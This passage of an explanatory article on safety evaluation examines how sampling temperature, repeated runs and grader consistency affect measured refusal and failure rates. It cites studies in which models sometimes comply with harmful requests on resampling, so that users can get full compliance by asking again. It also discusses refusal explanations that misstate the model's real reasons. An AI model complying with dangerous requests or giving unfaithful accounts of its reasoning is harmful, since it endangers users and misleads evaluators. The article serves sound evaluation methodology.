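The reply works best for vague claims about a single choice between two tokens, where an effect has the same direction at every temperature above zero. The model could therefore explain, without information about its temperature, that mentioning a child makes it more likely to refuse. It would need the temperature to give the size of the increase, which for fireworks is 5 points at T = 1 and 46 at T = 0.1. In longer responses, even the direction can change with temperature, as in the trained supervisor example.

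### The explanation is sampled too

The model decodes its explanation the same way as its answer, so the explanation can also vary between runs. Suppose a tester asks the model why it refused the fireworks request, and one choice between two tokens determines whether it cites the child or the general danger of fireworks. If it cites the child 60% of the time at T = 1, it does so 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and always under greedy decoding. Two testers who each sampled one explanation at T = 1 would disagree 48% of the time about whether the model had mentioned the child.

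A tester needs to sample several explanations as well as several answers, and to report the decoding setting used for each. If the answers were sampled at T = 1 but the explanations came from greedy decoding, the test would show only the most likely explanation, and users at T = 1 would often see a different one.

When the model reasons before it answers, a randomly sampled token can affect both the explanation and the answer. Suppose that at T = 1 the reasoning discusses the child's safety in half of all runs, depending on one sampled token. The model refuses in 90% of those runs and in 15% of the others, or 52.5% overall. When the prompt doesn't mention the child, the model refuses 47.5% of the time because of the general danger.

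About six in seven refusals follow a discussion of the child's safety, and that discussion raises the chance of refusal from 15% to 90%. For those refusals, an explanation citing the child may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. However, removing the child from the prompt changes the refusal rate by only 5 points, which suggests that the explanation is misleading. A tester could check whether the explanation is accurate for those refusals by resampling the passage about the child, as other researchers have done with individual sentences of reasoning.

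## What can a safety evaluation at one temperature establish?

A safety evaluation at one temperature can estimate how often a model misbehaves at that temperature. One failure is enough to show that the model sometimes misbehaves, but under sampling the evaluation can't show that it never does. To explain a failure, the evaluator has to compare many runs with and without a suspected cause, and the explanation applies to the setting they tested.

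### How often, whether ever, and why

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that runs at T = 1 and worries that it will help children make fireworks. To estimate how often this would happen, an evaluator runs realistic prompts at that temperature and counts the failures. If the model gives dangerous instructions in 20 of 400 runs of one prompt, the failure rate on that prompt is about 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

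The company may instead ask whether the chatbot ever does this. The literal answer is yes for any harmful text, because softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero. Top-p and top-k make some texts impossible, but usually leave a great many possible. A more useful question is whether failures happen more often than the company could accept.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below:

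$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 runs the limit is about 1%. If a million people a day sent such a prompt, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. The same formula gives the number of runs an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
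| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Such a limit requires independent runs, so 300 greedy runs of one prompt can't provide it. Those runs are identical apart from the effects of rounding errors, so they count as a single observation. A greedy refusal also doesn't put a useful limit on failures at T = 1, because the same model could comply in most of its replies at that temperature.

Running 300 different prompts once each at T = 1 gives a limit only on the average failure rate for prompts of that kind. If one of the 300 prompts fails half the time, the evaluator has a 50% chance of missing it.

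Explaining a failure usually takes more runs than finding one. If adding a consideration to the prompt raises the failure rate from 50% to 55%, an evaluator needs about 1,560 runs with it and 1,560 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance threshold. About 20 runs of each version of the prompt would be enough to detect a large effect, such as the child's effect on the sparklers prompt at T = 1. Rare failures require many more runs. If a consideration doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the evaluator needs about 23,500 runs of each version to detect the increase, although 3,000 runs would probably be enough to see a failure.

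### How much refusals vary between runs

Many safety benchmarks run each prompt once. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable a single run is, using 876 harmful requests and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

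Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label. The table gives this share for the five runs at each temperature and for all 20 runs together:

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
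| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because a model has more chances to respond differently in 20 runs than in five. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so in more than half of the unstable cases the model only moved between refusing and partly helping. Responses were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text and very stable for requests about self-harm.

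For Llama, Larsen also checked how often one run matched the majority label of the five runs at the same temperature, this time with a larger Llama model as the grader. Agreement fell from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 90.3% at T = 1. These figures make single runs look more reliable than they are, because the run being checked is one of the five. If a model refused a request half the time and complied otherwise, a run would still match the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time. The greedy figure also compares greedy runs only with each other, so it doesn't show how well one greedy run predicts replies at T = 1.

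Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and more at high temperatures. That is a sensible minimum for finding the most common label, which can still hide a serious problem. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise, the majority label over three runs will be a refusal 97% of the time. Reporting the number of failures preserves the harmful responses that a majority label leaves out.

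A user who gets a refusal can also ask again. In Larsen's data, at least one of the 20 replies complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Larsen estimates that in half of those cases a user would need no more than two attempts on average to get full compliance.

### The grader has a temperature too

A label can change even when the model's reply stays the same. Larsen found 643 requests to which Llama gave five greedy replies that were identical character for character, and 154 to which Qwen 2.5 did. The Claude grader gave identical replies different labels for one of the Llama requests and nine of the Qwen requests.

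At least nine of the 81 label changes that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 under greedy decoding therefore came from the grader. The true number may be much higher, because if the grader was equally inconsistent across all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 label changes by itself. Larsen left the grader at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called the grading model without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. For some items close to the pass mark, disagreement between pass and fail reached about 50% over 20 identical runs.

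Setting the grader's temperature to 0 reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even with top-k set to 1, which forces the grader to choose the most likely token, one or two of seven borderline items changed between runs. Seven borderline items can't establish how often this happens in an ordinary evaluation, but they do show that evaluators have to run a grader more than once on the same replies to measure its consistency. Tamba recommends reporting the disagreement alongside the scores.

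Grading errors affect the three questions differently. If a grader mislabels 5% of refusals as compliance and 5% of compliant replies as refusals, every measured effect shrinks by a tenth. The child's effect on the sparklers prompt at T = 1 would appear as 36 points instead of 40, which is tolerable. But if the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of refusals, the evaluator will see about ten false alarms for every real failure.

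A more consistent grader may still make the same mistake every time. On replies from Llama and Qwen 2.5, Larsen's two graders agreed on 89.1% of labels, but the Llama grader labelled 5.6% of replies as full compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. The choice of grader alone can therefore raise the measured rate by about half, which matters when comparing two published rates.

Grading errors that depend on the prompt are a particular problem for reason attributions. Mentioning a child in the prompt might lead the model to add safety warnings to the same dangerous instructions, and a grader might then label the reply as partial help. The measured compliance rate would fall even though the model gave the same instructions. An evaluator can catch this by reading a sample of replies to both versions of the prompt.

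### Is a higher temperature less safe?

In Larsen's study, the share of replies that complied fully was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%), even though individual decisions were generally less stable there. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text that failed to engage with the request. If so, the lower rate does not reflect better judgement about harm. Alternatively, the models may have had more ways to refuse than to comply, as in the earlier fireworks example.

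In other studies, the effect of temperature varied by model, so an evaluator can't assume that the highest temperature is the worst case. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared greedy decoding with T = 0.7. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for models based on Llama, while temperature made no discernible difference for models based on Mistral. In the Aithos insider-trading tests, violations rose with temperature in some models and fell in another.

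The average rate of successful attacks can also stay almost the same while individual decisions change. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They also varied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and collected about 322,000 replies. At T = 1, their measure of how often decisions flipped reached 53.0% among the more vulnerable models, even where that average rate changed only modestly.

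For example, suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, it always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80. At T = 1, it complies with each request 20% of the time. The average compliance rate is 20% in both cases. But if a user makes each request ten times, the model will comply at least once with only 20 of them under greedy decoding, and with about 89 at T = 1. The reasons for the safety failures may also differ, since something about the 20 requests determines the outcome under greedy decoding but makes no difference at T = 1.

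Prasad and Pal found that quantizing weights to four bits left the attack rate the same or lower in seven of nine models, although it raised the rate in SmolLM3-3B from 18.5% to 36.0%. Quantization and high temperature generally did not make each other's effects worse. These results are reassuring for companies that test a full-precision model and deploy a compressed one. They do not establish that the effect of a single consideration would stay the same, because quantization changes the logits slightly and could flip a near-tie under greedy decoding.

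Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they make decisions more consistent. Consistency helps an evaluator find and reproduce failures, but it can also make a particular failure more frequent. If a model complies with a dangerous request 60% of the time at T = 1, and whether it complies depends on which of two tokens it picks, greedy decoding would make it comply every time.

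### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A company that serves millions of users may care about failures that occur once in 10,000 replies. An evaluator who ran a prompt with that failure rate 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a more efficient method based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. The evaluator samples from a related model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the model being evaluated divided by its probability under the related model. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 10% in the related model and 0.01% in the model being evaluated. Each time it appears, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples it would appear about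 50 times and count as 0.05 failures, which gives the correct rate of 0.01%.

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They also used it to measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its prompt. The method is therefore promising for reason attributions, because an evaluator could compare the estimated failure rates with and without a consideration in the prompt, even if both rates were tiny.

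The estimate still applies to only one decoding setting, because the weights depend on probabilities that change with temperature. In principle, an evaluator could reweight the same samples for several temperatures, but this may work badly for long replies because a few samples can end up with almost all the weight.

The method also depends on the related model failing in the same ways as the deployed one. If the deployed model fails in a way that the related model almost never does, even a large sample may miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. Evaluators can instead measure the failure rate in several versions of a model that fail often, then extend the trend to the deployed version. This assumes that the trend continues into a range where they have seen few or no failures.

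### When the provider fixes the setting

Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, and later models reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The guide also says that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic's *Release notes* list the same restriction for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* still tells developers to omit all three parameters for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

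Other companies have restricted these settings less visibly. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that include a temperature but ignore the value, as the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports. OpenAI's rules vary. Users note in a table on the company's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, that reasoning models generally take no sampling parameters, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

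A rejected request at least alerts the evaluator to the problem, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7. Someone who used it to compare T = 0 with T = 1 would be comparing the default setting with itself. They would probably find no difference and might conclude that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on temperature.

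An evaluator can check whether the temperature setting took effect by asking for a short story 20 times with the same prompt at T = 0. If the stories already differ in their first few words, the setting probably had no effect. Rounding errors alone usually cause differences only later in the text, as they did in the test by Thinking Machines.

A fixed temperature makes it easier to measure how often a model misbehaves, because the evaluator automatically tests the setting that other customers of the same service get. But explaining the misbehavior takes more runs, because the evaluator can no longer compare two versions of a prompt by running each once under greedy decoding, and has to estimate an outcome rate for each instead. That may be an improvement, since the greedy result could have come from a near-tie. Outsiders also can't check whether an effect holds at other temperatures, or reproduce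 old greedy results on new models.

"The provider's default" is also less precise than a number, because the provider could change the default without changing the model's name. A report should therefore give the test date and the exact model version.

Anthropic now offers developers a different control, called effort, which affects how much the model thinks before and while it answers. Effort isn't a decoding setting, because it doesn't govern how logits become tokens. It can still change how much a consideration influences the answer, since longer reasoning gives the consideration more chances to come up. Fable 5.2 uses high effort by default and Opus 5.5 uses medium, so an evaluator who leaves both at their defaults is comparing effort levels as well as models.

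Evaluators of an open-weight model can choose any temperature, read the logits and test a consideration at several settings, but so can anyone else who downloads the model. The developer can recommend a temperature but can't enforce it, so no single setting is the deployed one.

### Testing the deployed setting or a range

If a company always runs its chatbot at T = 0.7, results at other temperatures describe a system that none of its customers use, and collecting them leaves fewer runs for testing at 0.7. If 3,000 runs at T = 0.7 produce no failures, an evaluator can put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate there. Spreading the same runs over ten temperatures would give a bound of about 1% at each. Testing only at the deployed temperature is therefore better for a company that controls the setting and wants to predict what its users will see.

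The argument fails when other people can change the setting, as they can with open-weight models and services that still accept a temperature. It also fails if the company changes the setting after testing and keeps relying on the old results. In the trained supervisor example, where the effect changes direction at about T = 0.32, a company that tested at T = 0.2 and moved to T = 0.7 would be wrong about which users were at risk.

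Testing a chatbot only with greedy decoding is hard to justify if it samples its replies in use. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that such tests systematically underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, which appear only when an evaluator takes many samples and varies the prompt. They distinguish bitwise determinism, where every run gives identical text, from distributional reproducibility, where the outcome rates stay the same though individual replies differ. Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires only distributional reproducibility.

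In reply to Thinking Machines, Joshi and colleagues go further and oppose making deterministic software the default. But deterministic software does not require greedy decoding. If an evaluator samples 1,000 replies at T = 1, records the random seeds and uses software that always adds numbers in the same order, another team with the same set-up can reproduce all 1,000. That team can check the reported failures and still have a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

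Testing at several temperatures is most useful for explaining a failure. If a consideration has a large effect under greedy decoding and almost none at T = 0.3, the model was probably close to a tie, and a small change in wording might have had the same effect. If the effect stays large from T = 0.3 to T = 1, a near-tie is a less likely explanation. The evaluator should include intermediate temperatures, because an effect can peak or change direction in the middle of the range.

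When a company controls the temperature, a reasonable compromise is to do most of the runs at the deployed temperature and a smaller number at a few others. The smaller samples would detect only large changes, but these are the most likely to make an explanation misleading. For an open-weight model, the evaluator has more reason to divide the runs evenly among the temperatures people are likely to use.

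### What to report before explaining a failure

Before a report says why a model misbehaved, it should give readers enough information to judge the evidence and repeat the test:

- **The system.** The report should name the exact model version, its numerical precision if known, the date, and the system prompt and tools that the model had.
- **The decoding setting.** This means temperature, top-p and top-k, or a statement that the provider fixed them. If the model has an effort setting, the report should include that too, and say whether the service applied the requested values or ignored them.
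- **The change to the prompt.** Readers need the original wording, the replacement, and the results of any control test with harmless rewording.
- **The results.** For each version of the prompt, the report should state the number of independent runs, the number of failures and the margin of error. Majority labels and averages over many prompts are not enough.
- **The grader.** The report should identify the grading model and its settings, define what counted as a failure, and state how often the grader disagreed with itself and with people.
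- **The selection of cases.** If the evaluator studied a prompt because the model had already failed on it, as in the UK AI Security Institute's replay, the report should say so.

Suppose an evaluator has tested the fireworks prompt and wants to report that the model refused because the prompt mentioned a child. A statement that met the main requirements could read: "At T = 1, without top-p or top-k, the model refused in 840 of 1,600 runs when the prompt included a sentence mentioning a ten-year-old and in 760 of 1,600 when we deleted that sentence. Mentioning the child raised the refusal rate by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.5). We did not test other temperatures."
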